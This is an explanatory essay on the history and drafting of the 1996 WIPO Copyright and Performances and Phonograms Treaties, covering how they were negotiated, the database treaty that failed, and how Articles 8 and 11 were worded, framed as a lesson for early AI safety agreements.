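# International agreements made before a technology's harms appear: the WIPO Internet Treaties and early AI safety agreements

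## What the two treaties are and why their timing matters

The WIPO Internet Treaties are two international agreements on copyright in the digital age: the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT). Preparatory work began in 1989, and a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted both treaties on 20 December 1996. The United States passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to implement them in October 1998. Napster, the program that made sharing music files with strangers widely popular, appeared in June 1999. The treaties took effect only later, the WCT on 6 March 2002 and the WPPT on 20 May 2002.

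Governments therefore agreed on the rules about two and a half years before the practice that most alarmed the record industry began, and the rules became binding between states almost three years after it began. An international agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence would face a similar timing problem, since it would also set duties before the worst harms its supporters fear. The copyright treaties are old enough for their results to be known.

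### Copyright, the Berne Convention and WIPO

Copyright gives the author of a work control over who may copy it, sell it or perform it in public. It protects the way an idea is expressed but not the idea itself, so songwriters may all write about heartbreak but may not copy each other's lyrics. Each country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so authors who want protection abroad depend on agreements between states.

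The main international copyright treaty is the Berne Convention of 1886. Its member countries give foreign authors the same protection as their own, require no registration, and generally protect works for at least fifty years after the author's death. Governments last revised it in 1971, when nearly all copies were physical objects. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administers Berne along with most other treaties on patents, trademarks and copyright, and convened the 1996 conference.

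There are two treaties because countries disagree about how the law should classify sound recordings. The United States protects recordings by copyright. Most countries instead protect performers and record producers through a separate body of law, called "related" or "neighbouring" rights. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recounts in *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996) and WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT)* (1998) that the European Union and others refused to bring recordings under the Berne Convention, and that the work split into two tracks in 1992.

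### How a treaty becomes law

Committees of experts draft a treaty, and then a conference of governments negotiates the final wording and adopts it. Adoption fixes the text but does not yet bind any state. A government that intends to join usually signs the treaty and later ratifies it. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and in many countries it needs the legislature's approval. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

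The United States signed both treaties on 12 April 1997. The President sent them to the Senate that July with recommendations for implementing legislation, and the Senate committee recommended consent on 14 October 1998. Argentina signed the WCT in September 1997 and ratified it in November 1999, but the treaty did not take effect there until 6 March 2002, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996)*. The delay arose because each treaty could take effect only three months after thirty states had joined. Gabon became the thirtieth member of the WCT in December 2001 and Honduras the thirtieth of the WPPT on 20 February 2002, as WIPO (2002) announced when the WCT came into force.

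Even then, the treaties place duties on states, not on people who copy songs. A record company that wants to sue someone generally does so under the national law that implements the treaty, and a country can pass that law before the treaty takes effect. The United States passed the DMCA in October 1998, eight months before Napster and more than three years before either treaty took effect, so their entry into force in 2002 changed little for Americans.

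### What each treaty requires

The WCT requires its members to apply the substance of the Berne Convention, whether or not they belong to it, and to protect computer programs and original databases as copyright works. It gives authors control over the distribution of copies and, for some kinds of work, over commercial rental. It also gives them the making-available right, which lets them decide whether a work goes online where people can access it at a time and place they choose. The treaty also introduced two new duties. Members must provide legal remedies against breaking technological measures, which are technical locks, such as encryption, that authors use to restrict access or copying. Laws of this kind are called anti-circumvention rules. Members must also act against the removal of electronic labels that identify a work, its owner or its terms of use. According to WIPO's summary, national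 exceptions must pass a "three-step test": they must be confined to special cases, not interfere with normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the author's interests.

The WPPT does much the same for performers and for the producers of phonograms, its term for sound recordings. Both groups receive rights over copying, distribution, rental and making available for at least fifty years, and members must protect their locks and labels in the same way. Only performers gain control over the recording of their live performances and "moral rights" to be named and to object to distortions that harm their reputation. The treaty excludes performances in films because the United States argued strongly against including them. For ordinary radio play, the treaty provides only a right to payment, and a state may opt out of providing it.

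### The internet that negotiators could observe

Very few people were online when the treaties were adopted. In 1996, 1.3 of every hundred people in the world used the internet, according to World Bank figures republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in FRED's *Internet users for the World*. The figure was 4.6 in 1999, the year of Napster, and 67.4 in 2023. The United States was well ahead of the average, but the Pew Research Center called the numbers "still modest" in *News Attracts Most Internet Users* (1996), a set of surveys released four days before the Geneva conference adopted the treaties. Pew found that 22% of Americans went online from home, work or school by September 1996, up from 14% in June 1995. Web use grew much faster, with 73% of those online having tried the web, up from 21% a year earlier.

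Web connections were slow in 1996. GVU (1996), a research centre at the Georgia Institute of Technology, surveyed web users between 10 October and 10 November that year. Respondents found the questionnaire online, so they were probably keener than the average user, and half of them spent more than ten hours a week on the web. Even so, 51% used a modem rated at 28,800 bits per second, and 72% had that speed or less. The latter share had risen from 61% over two rounds of the survey, presumably because newcomers were dialling in from home. Three-quarters of respondents named speed as a problem, far more than named any other.

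Sound on a compact disc takes up about 1.41 million bits per second, so a 28,800-bit-per-second modem running at its full rated speed needs 49 seconds to carry one second of music, and more than three and a quarter hours to carry a four-minute song. Engineers at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany led the development of the MP3 format, which cuts a CD audio file to roughly a tenth of its size, as Cult of Mac notes in *Today in Apple history*. At that size, the same song takes about twenty minutes, which is tedious but possible.

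The MP3 format was already known in 1996. According to *30 years of MP3* (Haas, 2020), its technical design had been settled since November 1992, and the project team chose the ".mp3" file ending on 14 July 1995. But few devices could play the files yet. A prototype portable player from 1994 held about a minute of music, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *The mp3 History*. The first commercially successful portable player, the Rio PMP300, went on sale in 1998 and held up to an hour, according to the Computer History Museum.

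Some people were already copying music illegally in this form. TorrentFreak's *The Dawn of Online Music Piracy* describes Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web, as full of pirated music files by late 1995, although most were demonstrations of the technology and few were whole songs. Converting a CD track to MP3 tied up a computer for an hour. In August 1996, Compress 'Da Audio became the first group in the organised piracy underground to adopt the format. It released one Metallica song, split across four floppy disks sent by post.

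In the Georgia Tech survey, however, respondents aged 19 to 25 who knew their connection speed tended to report fast ones, which the survey's compilers attributed to university networks running at over a million bits per second. A compressed song takes about half a minute to download at that speed. The conditions for mass copying therefore existed at universities before the treaties were finished, but a negotiator who looked at the typical user would have missed them. The legal supply of music online stayed small until shortly before Napster's launch. According to *The Emergence of Napster and P2P File Sharing in 1999*, the top track on the download site MP3.com in February 1999 was by Beethoven.

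### Anticipatory agreements

An anticipatory agreement is an international agreement that sets rules for a technology before the main harm it addresses has occurred on a significant scale. The definition does not depend on how much the negotiators know, which varies a good deal.

Sometimes nobody has imagined the harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the example of the motor car in 1908, when no one could have foreseen what leaded petrol and exhaust fumes would do once cars filled the cities. Governments cannot write a specific duty to prevent a harm nobody has imagined. The most they can do is set up a body that watches for harms and has the power to act later.

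In other cases people have predicted a harm that nobody has yet observed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that this is more common than it sounds, because new technologies often do damage in familiar ways. A factory may use a new process and still emit pollutants whose behaviour chemists know well. In such cases negotiators can draft real duties, but they have to guess at the form and size of the harm, and they have no incidents to check the remedy against.

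A harm may also have appeared on a small scale, among hobbyists or in a single industry. Negotiators can then examine it, but they may mistake its early form for its final one. Someone who studied music piracy in the autumn of 1996, for example, would have learned about an early form in which people mailed floppy disks.

The 1996 treaties mainly addressed predicted harms, though a few early cases had already appeared. The negotiators plainly feared digital copying, since a law against breaking copy locks makes sense only if copying is expected to be a problem. The making-available right also describes on-demand delivery over a network fairly exactly, and pirated files were already in circulation. But ordinary listeners were not yet copying from one another on a mass scale, and there is little sign that the conference pictured this. Its dispute over liability concerned telephone companies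 and internet service providers, which carry the traffic. Neither treaty has a provision on software that lets people copy from one another's computers.

The UCLA article helps explain why the prediction was half right. According to the article, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention are among the hardest to manage. Unauthorised copying was as old as the printing press, so lawyers could reason about it with some confidence. But how many people would do it, and whether they would feel it was wrong, depended on prices, habits and software that did not yet exist.

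### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge set out the general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology's course while it is young, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), who quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later writers cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with the rest of his argument.

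The rest of Collingridge's argument matters for treaties. He thought control becomes costly because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. The UCLA article also stresses a political cause: firms and users who profit from a technology band together to defend it. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such choices can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and can be undone at little expense.

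Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a weakness in this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct takes money and effort, and a decision-maker has to judge how much is justified. That requires some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody has. If ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. Croy answered that ignorance is rarely total. Prediction comes in degrees, and most technologies fall between the car of 1908 and the car of today.

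The internet of 1996 supports this objection. The negotiators knew enough to name unauthorised digital copying as the danger, but they didn't know who would do the copying or with what tools. On Collingridge's account, they also had the advantage of acting early, before a large public had grown used to free music online or any big company depended on it for income.

Collingridge wrote about how technologies become entrenched, but rules can become entrenched too. Once governments have ratified a treaty and written it into their statutes, and industries have built products and contracts on those statutes, some of them will defend the rule. The result is rigidity, meaning that the rule is hard to change even after experience has shown it to be wrong or out of date. An early agreement may influence a technology while it is still easy to change, but the agreement itself may then be hard to revise.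 Partial knowledge of the kind the Geneva delegates had is therefore a reason both to act early and to include some means of correction.

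## How the treaties were put on the agenda and adopted

The negotiations that led to the WIPO Internet Treaties began as an effort to update the Berne Convention. In 1989 the convention's member states approved a WIPO work programme that provided for a committee of experts to consider whether it needed a protocol, meaning a supplementary agreement. According to the chairman's memorandum that opens WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996), the protocol would mainly clarify existing rules, or set new ones, where there was doubt about how far Berne applied. The committee met in November 1991 and February 1992. Later in 1992 governments split the work between two committees and gave the copyright committee ten topics, none of which was the internet: computer programs, databases, rental, compulsory licences for recording music, compulsory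 licences for broadcasting, distribution and imports, the term of protection for photographs, satellite broadcasting, enforcement, and equal treatment of foreign authors.

None of the ten topics concerned computer networks, although specialists were already discussing them. WIPO held a three-day symposium on digital technology and copyright at Harvard in spring 1993 (WIPO, 1993). The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 105-25* lists digital uses among the programme's original purposes, but it was written after the treaties and may reflect hindsight. In mid-1996, Peter Jaszi wrote in *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* that copyright on the internet had played no part in the talks for most of the previous five years.

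### The White Paper and the "digital agenda"

The subject came from Washington, where a working group of the Clinton administration began hearings on copyright and the internet in late 1993. Its chairman, Bruce Lehman, was the commissioner of patents and trademarks and also led the American delegation to WIPO. He had earlier lobbied for the copyright industry. The group published a preliminary report in July 1994 and its final report, the White Paper, in September 1995. The White Paper proposed to treat sending a work over a network as distributing a copy, to outlaw devices and services for getting around technological protection measures, and to punish people who falsify copyright labels. Both houses of Congress received bills to this effect the same month.

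The administration released the White Paper in Geneva and Washington simultaneously. Jaszi, a law professor at American University who opposed its proposals, took this as a signal that the proposals were a template for other countries too. WIPO's committees had worked from papers by its own staff until December 1994, but by the time the White Paper appeared, the Director General had invited governments to submit proposals. The United States submitted its own in November 1995, including a ban on circumvention that Jaszi thought was arguably stricter than the one before Congress.

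The European Union worked closely with the Americans on what became known as the "digital agenda". Online transmission had not been on the 1992 list of topics, but by February 1996, within five months of the White Paper, it was a main topic of the committees' session. *The February 1996 discussions on a possible Berne Protocol* (Haeck, 1996) reported three legal routes to much the same result. Governments could extend the existing right of communication to the public, create a new transmission right, or broaden the distribution right to cover transmissions, as the American bill did. Delegates were close to agreeing on which acts the law should cover, though not on what to call the right. A majority also favoured legal protection for technological measures. The committees recommended a diplomatic conference for December.

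### Why the United States went to Geneva before Congress had acted

The American bill seemed likely to pass at first. It had sponsors in both parties, and Lehman predicted that it would pass before the spring of 1996. In *Digital Copyright* (2001), Jessica Litman, a law professor who took part in the opposition, describes how it stalled. The bill would have added only about a thousand words to the copyright statute, but it would have prohibited any product designed to defeat a protective mechanism, even if the product had legitimate uses, and it had none of the exceptions that usually limit copyright.

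Library groups, law professors and civil libertarians objected early and got little attention. Adam Eisgrau, a lobbyist for the American Library Association, told Jaszi that Congress regularly ignored non-profit groups and would take notice only if businesses objected as well. Jaszi therefore invited telephone companies, online services and makers of computers and consumer electronics to a meeting at his university. Several of those present formed a temporary alliance, the Digital Future Coalition, though they had little in common beyond a wish to stop the bill as it stood. Much of the coalition's later budget and most of its legislative strategy came from a lobby of companies that made and sold recording equipment and depended on the public's freedom to tape at home. The opponents also organised over the internet, which few of the bill's supporters yet knew how to use.

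The telephone and online companies objected in particular that the bill did not settle when a service provider would be liable for copying by its customers. Congress sponsored negotiations among the parties, but these were inconclusive, and by the middle of 1996 nobody expected the bill to advance that session.

An interviewer then asked Lehman what the administration would do if the bill failed. In his answer, published in late June and quoted by Jaszi, Lehman said the administration would go to Geneva in December and try to negotiate new treaties. The Senate would have to approve them, and Congress might have to pass laws to carry them out, which "gives us a sort of second bite of the apple". A treaty would help the administration because Congress, which had been weighing the bill on its merits, would also have to consider whether the United States should back out of an agreement its own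 government had sought.

Lehman was more direct in a 2013 talk. According to the notes in Tushnet (2013), in *DMCA conference*, he said that the many people who had accused him of making an end run around Congress were right, and called it "a deliberate end run". He defended it by saying that the problem was both domestic and international, because the internet crosses national borders. Most of America's trading partners also lacked the broad distribution right on which American lawyers relied. A US statute would have done little about copies sent from countries where sending them was lawful.

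This is a good argument for having a treaty, and Lehman was not alone in making it. South Africa's delegate told the Geneva conference that a single act of copying might cross several borders and that national laws could not deal with it. But the argument doesn't explain why the treaty had to come before the national law. Lehman's remark of June 1996 is better evidence on that point because he made it while the bill was failing. Even so, the treaty was not simply a fallback, since the administration took its proposals to Geneva in September 1995, when Lehman still expected Congress to pass them quickly.

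Critics made two objections at the time. Jaszi questioned whether it was legitimate or prudent for the U.S. government to ask other countries to accept rules on which Americans were deeply divided. He expected the losing side at home to fight the treaties in Geneva, then in the Senate, and then over the implementing law, so the United States might end up unable to deliver what it had demanded. He thought a domestic consensus was likely within months and could then serve as the model for a treaty.

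Pamela Samuelson, in the Wired article *The Copyright Grab*, was more concerned with what would happen if the rules proved wrong. A country bound by treaty could not freely loosen its own law. Undoing the damage would require a new treaty, which "would take years, if it could be done at all", and those who had gained from the first would resist it. She also complained that WIPO's meetings were open only to governments and to intellectual property professionals from interest groups.

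Jaszi correctly predicted that the opponents would go to Geneva. The embarrassment he feared did not follow, because the Senate committee recommended consent and Congress passed the DMCA. Samuelson's complaint about access was only partly right. At the opening session, Lehman himself proposed admitting the United States Telephone Association as an observer. David Nimmer attended on its behalf, as he records in *Time and Space* (1998), but ordinary internet users had no comparable delegation.

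Accounts of Lehman's later views differ. Geist (2009), in *Ficsor Attacks*, wrote that Lehman had acknowledged that the treaties and the DMCA were a policy failure. According to Tushnet's notes, Lehman in 2013 called the DMCA's changes modest and largely blamed the record companies for their own troubles.

### The drafts and the conference

Jukka Liedes, the Finnish official who chaired both committees, prepared the texts for the conference. Governments had never settled how many treaties they wanted, so Liedes could choose the number. On 30 August 1996, WIPO issued three drafts. One covered copyright, one covered performers and record producers, and one would have created a new right in databases. African governments then met to study the drafts in Casablanca in November, Asian governments in Chiang Mai, and Latin American governments in Geneva the week before the conference.

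The conference opened on Monday 2 December and spent more than three of its nineteen days on procedure, as WIPO's *Summary Minutes, Plenary* (1997) show. Delegates argued over who should hold which office and whether the European Community could cast votes for member states that were not in the room. They decided by 40 votes to 27 that it could not. They did not elect a president, Esther Mshai Tolle of Kenya, or begin their opening statements until Thursday.

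In those statements, delegations disagreed about whether to act early. The European Community and its member states urged speed, warning that governments might not get another chance for many years. Japan expected on-demand network technology to intensify over the next five years and considered it the most important matter before the conference. India's delegate disagreed with acting early. He said that the long-term effects of digital technology could only be guessed at, so new rights should come gradually, and that international rules should not run too far ahead of national laws. He attributed the proposed rules on technological measures to "techno-pessimism".

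Developing countries did not vote as a bloc. In *WIPO*, filed from Geneva three days after the conference closed, Raghavan (1996) reported that some hoped to exploit the Americans' anxiety for a quick result and write broad public-interest limits into the text. Others thought the field was changing too fast for fixed rules and wanted freedom to legislate at home. American industry was also split, which weakened the US delegation. One participant from a developing country told Raghavan that this was why the United States could not impose its norms as it usually tried to.

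The main groups came away with the following.

| Group | What it sought | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Film, music, publishing and software companies | Control over online delivery, a ban on circumvention tools, control over imports, wider rental rights | The making-available right and a more loosely worded duty on circumvention; no control over imports and only limited rental rights |
| Telephone and online companies | No liability for carrying infringing material or for temporary copies made by their equipment | The conference dropped the draft article on temporary copies |
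| Libraries and educators | Room for exceptions such as fair use | Preambles that recognise education, research and access to information, and freedom to make exceptions in national law |
| Scientists | Delay of the database treaty | Delay |
| African Group | More study of databases, protection for folklore | Delay on databases, rights for performers of folklore, later talks on folklore itself |
| Asian governments | National choice over imports, narrower rights over copying | National choice over imports; a contested statement on digital storage |
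| Latin American and Caribbean governments | Stronger rights for authors and performers, balanced against education and culture | Most of the rights they supported, but none for performers in films |

On the evening of 20 December the conference adopted both treaties by consensus. Delegates failed to reach consensus only on an agreed statement about storing works in digital form. An agreed statement is an interpretation that a conference adopts alongside a treaty to settle what its articles mean. Delegates approved this one for the copyright treaty by 51 votes to 5, with 30 abstentions. The Philippines had the minutes record that such a statement could not count as an agreement of all the parties.

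The adopted treaties were more modest than the drafts. According to Raghavan, the prevailing view was that too little was known to write detailed worldwide rules, so the conference should agree on broad principles and leave countries flexibility in applying them. The European Community's representative conceded that the treaties had not really created new rights. Japan's delegate was pleased but regretted that some very important issues remained open, and blamed the tight timetable.

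### The treaty that failed

The database treaty had the same chairman, sponsors and deadline as the other two. It would have addressed a gap in copyright, which protects a collection of facts only if their selection or arrangement is original. In 1991 the United States Supreme Court held in *Feist* that an alphabetical telephone directory does not qualify, however much work went into it. Database publishers wanted a right based on investment instead. The European Union created one in a directive of March 1996. The right lasted fifteen years, and foreign companies could get it only if their own countries offered similar protection.

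WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property* (1996) would have extended legal protection for databases worldwide. It covered any database that represented a substantial investment, on paper or in electronic form, published or not. James Love's *A Primer On The Proposed WIPO Treaty On Database Extraction Rights* (1996), a critique for the Consumer Project on Technology, explained that the owner could forbid others to extract or use any substantial part of the contents, and that many small extractions could add up to a substantial one. The Europeans proposed a term of fifteen years and the Americans twenty-five. Any substantial revision would start a new term, so protection for a database in regular use might never expire.

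The committees had little time to examine the subject. The European Union proposed treaty language in February 1996, and the United States did so in May. Haeck reported that delegates at the February session agreed the subject needed further study. Several delegates said so again in May. Congress held no hearings on the matching American bill.

American scientists learned of the plan late. On 9 October the presidents of the three national academies, which advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, wrote to Mickey Kantor, the Secretary of Commerce. In the letter, which Love reprinted, they accepted that database companies deserved reasonable protection, but objected that the draft had no exception like fair use, which lets researchers and teachers make limited use of copyrighted works without permission. They said this would most hurt scientists who combined several data sets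 or worked with constantly revised records. They added that very few people at the government's science agencies seemed to know of the plan, and urged against hasty action in December.

Five national library organisations also wrote letters, and the advisers to the government's Federal Networking Council issued a resolution, according to *Sources of information*, a bibliography of the dispute. The international science council's data committee (ICSU/CODATA) took a similar position in its *Position Paper On Access To Databases*. The president of the American Physical Society asked Kantor to defer the negotiations, and Lehman replied that the treaty process must "not be derailed or delayed", as quoted in Park's *Digital Agenda* (1996). The administration was less united than his reply suggested. According to campaigners in *Database extraction and Internet Copyrights* (1996), the White House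 told them on 6 November that it did not support the wording of the American database bill.

In their opening statements in Geneva, nineteen delegations asked for more study or discussion of the database proposal or questioned the need for it. South Africa had consulted widely at home and found almost unanimous opposition. Pakistan said it was in no position to negotiate such a treaty, and India saw no hope of concluding one. On 11 December the conference's steering committee asked Liedes for consolidated texts of "the two treaties", with databases left out. On the last evening the conference adopted a recommendation on future work. According to Raghavan, Lehman then told reporters that the committee of experts had put forward the failed proposals. But the United States had submitted its own database text in May.

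Raghavan credited protests by American scientists and public-interest groups with the treaty's defeat. The protests probably did weaken the treaty's strongest sponsor, but the minutes suggest that many governments would have balked anyway. *History of Database Protection* (Linn, 2000) found that by March 2000 none of the database bills introduced in Congress had become law, and Europe was still the only region with the new right.

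### Five conditions for early agreement

Five conditions help explain why governments could agree on copyright for the internet so soon: an existing forum, a strong sponsor, low cost to governments, few companies that already depended on the rival practice, and vague wording. Each can be checked against the failed treaty, but one success and one failure are too few to show how much each condition mattered.

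WIPO provided the forum. It had a mandate loose enough to include a new subject, committees that had met since 1991, and a fixed date for a conference. Without these, the American proposals of 1995 could hardly have become treaties in fifteen months. But a forum is not enough, since the database proposal had the same advantages and failed. Delegates had treaty language on databases for only ten months, and the forum could not make up for that late start.

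The National Academies' *Bits of Power* (1997) attributes the negotiations largely to the urging of the United States and the European Union. Both backed all three drafts, so their sponsorship alone does not explain why the conference adopted the copyright drafts but not the database draft. The copyright drafts also met opposition, but their opponents wanted something the conference could provide. Telephone companies could accept a copyright treaty once the conference removed the article that threatened them. The scientists wanted no database treaty until someone had studied the consequences, and two weeks of redrafting in December could not meet that demand.

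The copyright treaties also placed few demands on governments, which had to pass new laws but did not have to spend much public money, accept inspections or give up military or industrial capacity. The new duties built on the Berne Convention, to which 119 countries already belonged by August 1996. A database right would have cost governments more directly, because they pay for much of the research that depends on free use of data. Linn noted that American agencies were increasingly buying scientific data from private suppliers instead of collecting it.

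The clearest difference was in who already depended on the practice that the rules would restrict. In December 1996, no large company or large group of users relied on free music online, so nobody organised to defend it. Companies that did rely on copying, such as telephone carriers and equipment makers, lobbied to protect their interests. By contrast, scientists, libraries and publishers who built new products from existing data already re-used facts routinely, and they could describe exactly what they would lose. Governments found it easier to agree on rules for the internet partly because many of the people they were about to regulate did not yet know that the rules would affect them.

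Vague wording also helped the copyright treaties get adopted. They could refer back to the Berne Convention for their basic concepts and leave much of the rest to national law, so governments that disagreed about technological measures could still accept the same article. The database draft could not easily use vague wording because it proposed a wholly new right. It had to define a database, a substantial investment, a forbidden extraction and a term of protection, and each definition gave somebody a reason to object.

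## How the articles were worded for technology nobody had seen

WIPO published Liedes's draft of the copyright treaty with his notes on each article, and it keeps the adopted text in its treaty database. The delegates in Geneva loosened the draft's rule on technological measures, tightened its rule on electronic labels and barely changed its rule on online delivery. They also deleted three articles and added one, so draft Article 13, for example, became Article 11.

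With precise wording, governments and companies know what they must do, but the article covers only products its drafter can picture. Loose wording can cover products nobody has invented yet, but someone else then has to decide what it means. The delegates handled this trade-off differently from article to article.

### From a ban on devices to a duty to protect

Draft Article 13 required each state to make it unlawful to import, make or distribute a "protection-defeating device", or to offer a service that did the same job. The ban covered devices whose "primary purpose or primary effect" was to get around a system that prevented or hindered copying, or any other act within the author's rights. It applied only if the supplier knew, or had good reason to know, that somebody would use the device for an unauthorised act of this kind.

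According to WIPO's *Notes on Article 13* (1996), Liedes chose not to use a narrower test, "specifically designed or adapted to circumvent", because he wanted wider coverage. The narrower test would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by showing that it had designed its product for something else, while the broader one let a court disregard the design and look at what the product mainly did. The notes allowed states to adjust the ban so that it would not hinder lawful practices or the use of public-domain works. China had suggested that governments study the whole subject further.

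The delegates kept the aim and removed nearly all the detail. Article 11 as adopted is one sentence of 59 words. It requires members to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of technological measures, and it does not mention devices, services or what a supplier knows. The conference did not explain the article elsewhere. WIPO's list of agreed statements covers nine of the treaty's articles, but not Article 11. Almost every phrase in Article 11 therefore leaves a decision to national legislators.

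| Words in Article 11 | What each state has to decide |
|---|---|
| "adequate legal protection" | Whether to forbid only the breaking of locks or also the supply of tools that break them, and what exceptions to allow |
| "effective legal remedies" | Whether offenders face damages, court orders, fines or prison |
| "circumvention" | Whether it includes avoiding a lock without breaking it, for example by recording the sound from a loudspeaker |
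| "effective technological measures" | Whether a lock still counts once anybody can download a tool that opens it |
| "in connection with the exercise of their rights" | Whether the duty extends to a lock that mainly serves some other business purpose, such as keeping out rival spare parts |
| "not authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law" | What to do when the same lock blocks both illegal copying and lawful uses such as quotation |

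The treaty's general article on enforcement is little help with the second row. It calls for quick remedies that deter, but only against infringements of the rights in the treaty. Breaking a digital lock is a separate wrong, and a person can do it without infringing any right. Liedes had noticed this gap, so his draft had a separate clause on remedies for circumvention.

The delegates stated a result and left the terms open, so the rule does not depend on the locks or gadgets of 1996. A government can apply it to an encrypted disc, a streaming service or an electronic book without amending the treaty. But a company cannot tell from the treaty what it may sell, and two countries can both comply while one jails people for conduct that the other allows. Article 11 also sets no upper limit on protection. Liedes's notes describe the treaty's rights as minimums that any country may exceed, so the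 loose wording permits very strict laws as well as mild ones.

The adopted article is also broader than the draft in one respect. Draft Article 13 applied to people who supplied devices or services, while Article 11 concerns circumvention itself, which on an ordinary reading includes a person breaking a lock at home.

### A program that unlocks DVDs

Suppose film companies encrypt their DVDs and give the keys only to makers of licensed players, and nobody sells a licensed player for a certain kind of computer. A programmer who owns one writes software that decrypts the discs and publishes it free on the web. Most people who download it want to watch films they have bought, but the software can also save an unprotected copy.

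A court applying the draft would first consider the program's primary purpose or effect. The programmer could argue that the purpose is to watch films and that decryption is only a step toward that. This argument might succeed about the program's purpose, but it is weaker about its effect, because the software works by defeating the encryption. Hiding the decryption code inside a larger media player would not help much, since the definition also covered components of other products.

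The court would then have to consider what the programmer knew. A programmer who gave the software to one friend, for watching discs the friend owned, might be safe, but one who published it on the web would have good reason to know that some users would make illegal copies. Publishing it would therefore probably be unlawful, unless the country had used the latitude in Liedes's notes to exempt such software.

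The draft's definition covered only locks that prevented or hindered acts within the author's rights. Encryption that hinders copying would probably qualify on that ground alone. Watching a film at home does not normally need the author's permission, but draft Article 7 treated temporary copies as copies, and a computer makes these in its memory while playing a film. States could exempt such copies only if the author had authorised the viewing or the law permitted it. A film company could have argued that it had authorised viewing only on licensed players. Together, the two draft articles might have given film companies some control over the machines on which people watched their own discs.

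Under the adopted text, the programmer's legal position depends on the country. One government could reason that watching a purchased disc is lawful, so the treaty does not require it to protect the disc's encryption against people who only want to watch. It could punish people who decrypt discs to copy them illegally, but keep the software legal. A second government could reason that the encryption also restricts illegal copying, that few people can decrypt a disc without help, and that protection is adequate only if the law also bans the tools. It could outlaw the program and even the act of watching with it. Under Article 11, neither government has a clear reason to think the other is in breach.

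A third government would struggle to defend the argument that a lock is no longer "effective" once one hobbyist has broken it, and that the duty to protect it has therefore lapsed. An unbreakable lock needs no law against breaking it, so the article would have almost no use if a single success ended the protection.

So the programmer would probably have lost under the draft and may win or lose under the treaty. Draft Article 13 did not prohibit the owner who only watches the disc from using a device, whereas Article 11 allows a country to prohibit this and may, on a strict reading, require it to. The conference made the rule less specific, which made it more acceptable to governments but riskier for this owner.

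### Online delivery without a named technology

Article 8 needed much less rewriting. The European Community proposed its wording in May 1996, Liedes copied it into his draft, and the conference adopted it with small changes.

The article filled a gap in the Berne Convention, whose rules on communication had been added piecemeal. All authors could control the broadcasting of their work, but their rights over other kinds of communication depended on the type of work. A composer had a broad right over communicating a performance to the public, a novelist had a similar right only over recitations of the novel, and a photographer had none. Liedes observed that written works, including computer programs, were by then among the main things people sent over networks.

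Article 8 gives authors control over any communication of their works to the public, including making a work available so that people can reach it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". The article does not mention the internet, computers, files, downloads or copies. Its only reference to equipment is "by wire or wireless means", which covers nearly any form of transmission.

According to Liedes's notes, "public" was meant to exclude private messages, and the element of individual choice to exclude broadcasting, since a broadcaster decides when the programme goes out. The article applies whether the signal is analogue or digital, and whether the user gets a copy or only sees or hears the work, so it covers downloaded and streamed songs equally. It also covers a case the delegates seem not to have pictured, where a listener opens a folder of songs to strangers and leaves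 the computer running. The strangers are members of the public, and each chooses when and from where to fetch a song.

The treaty's rule for on-demand access is its best example of a rule that could outlast the technology of its day. It worked because the drafters described the effect on the public, and on-demand access looks much the same to the user whatever equipment provides it. They had no comparable effect to describe in Article 11, because whether a digital lock is "effective" depends on the lock and on the skill of the people trying to break it.

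The neutral wording also settled the argument about what to call the right. Liedes said "communication" could bridge national laws using that word and those using "transmission", and pointed out that the French text of the Berne Convention already used *transmission* in several places where the English text used "communication". In an agreed statement, the conference limited the distribution and rental rights to copies that circulate as physical objects, rather than relying on the distribution right as the White Paper had. Authors must therefore rely on Article 8 for the treaty's protection online.

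Article 8 describes poorly who has done the communicating. If a company puts a film on its own server, the company is plainly responsible. But when several parties contribute, by supplying the file, the software, the index or the connection, the article does not divide responsibility among them. Liedes stressed in his notes that he was defining only the scope of the author's right, and that liability for violating it was a matter for national law. He also left the meaning of "public" to national law. The article therefore does not settle whether a friend's twenty acquaintances are a public, or whether a software supplier is liable for what its users do.

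### Disputes that became agreed statements

Telephone and internet companies wanted more certainty than this. The draft offered some reassurance, but only in its notes, where Liedes wrote that providing server space, connections or equipment for routing signals did not count as communication. The conference moved the point into an agreed statement on Article 8, which says that the "mere provision of physical facilities for enabling or making a communication" is not in itself communication.

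The companies gained something when the wording moved from the chairman's notes to an agreed statement, because an agreed statement expresses the view of the whole conference. The conference could satisfy them this way without reopening an article that most governments liked. Under the statement, a company that only owns cables is safe from a claim that it has communicated the works that pass through them. But a company that keeps an index of its users' songs does more than provide facilities, and one that distributes a program may provide no physical facilities at all. The statement also covers only communication, so a claim that a company had made copies, or had knowingly helped others to infringe, would raise different questions.

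The question of copies was more difficult. A computer cannot show a page or play a song without first copying some of it into working memory, and the machines that relay data across a network also briefly store pieces of it. Draft Article 7 would have confirmed that the author's right of reproduction covers all copies, "whether permanent or temporary". Liedes gave two main reasons. Countries already interpreted the Berne Convention differently on this point, and he thought a right so central to copyright should mean roughly the same thing everywhere. He also expected that some valuable uses of works might come to rely entirely on temporary copies, and a right that excluded them would then lose much of its value.

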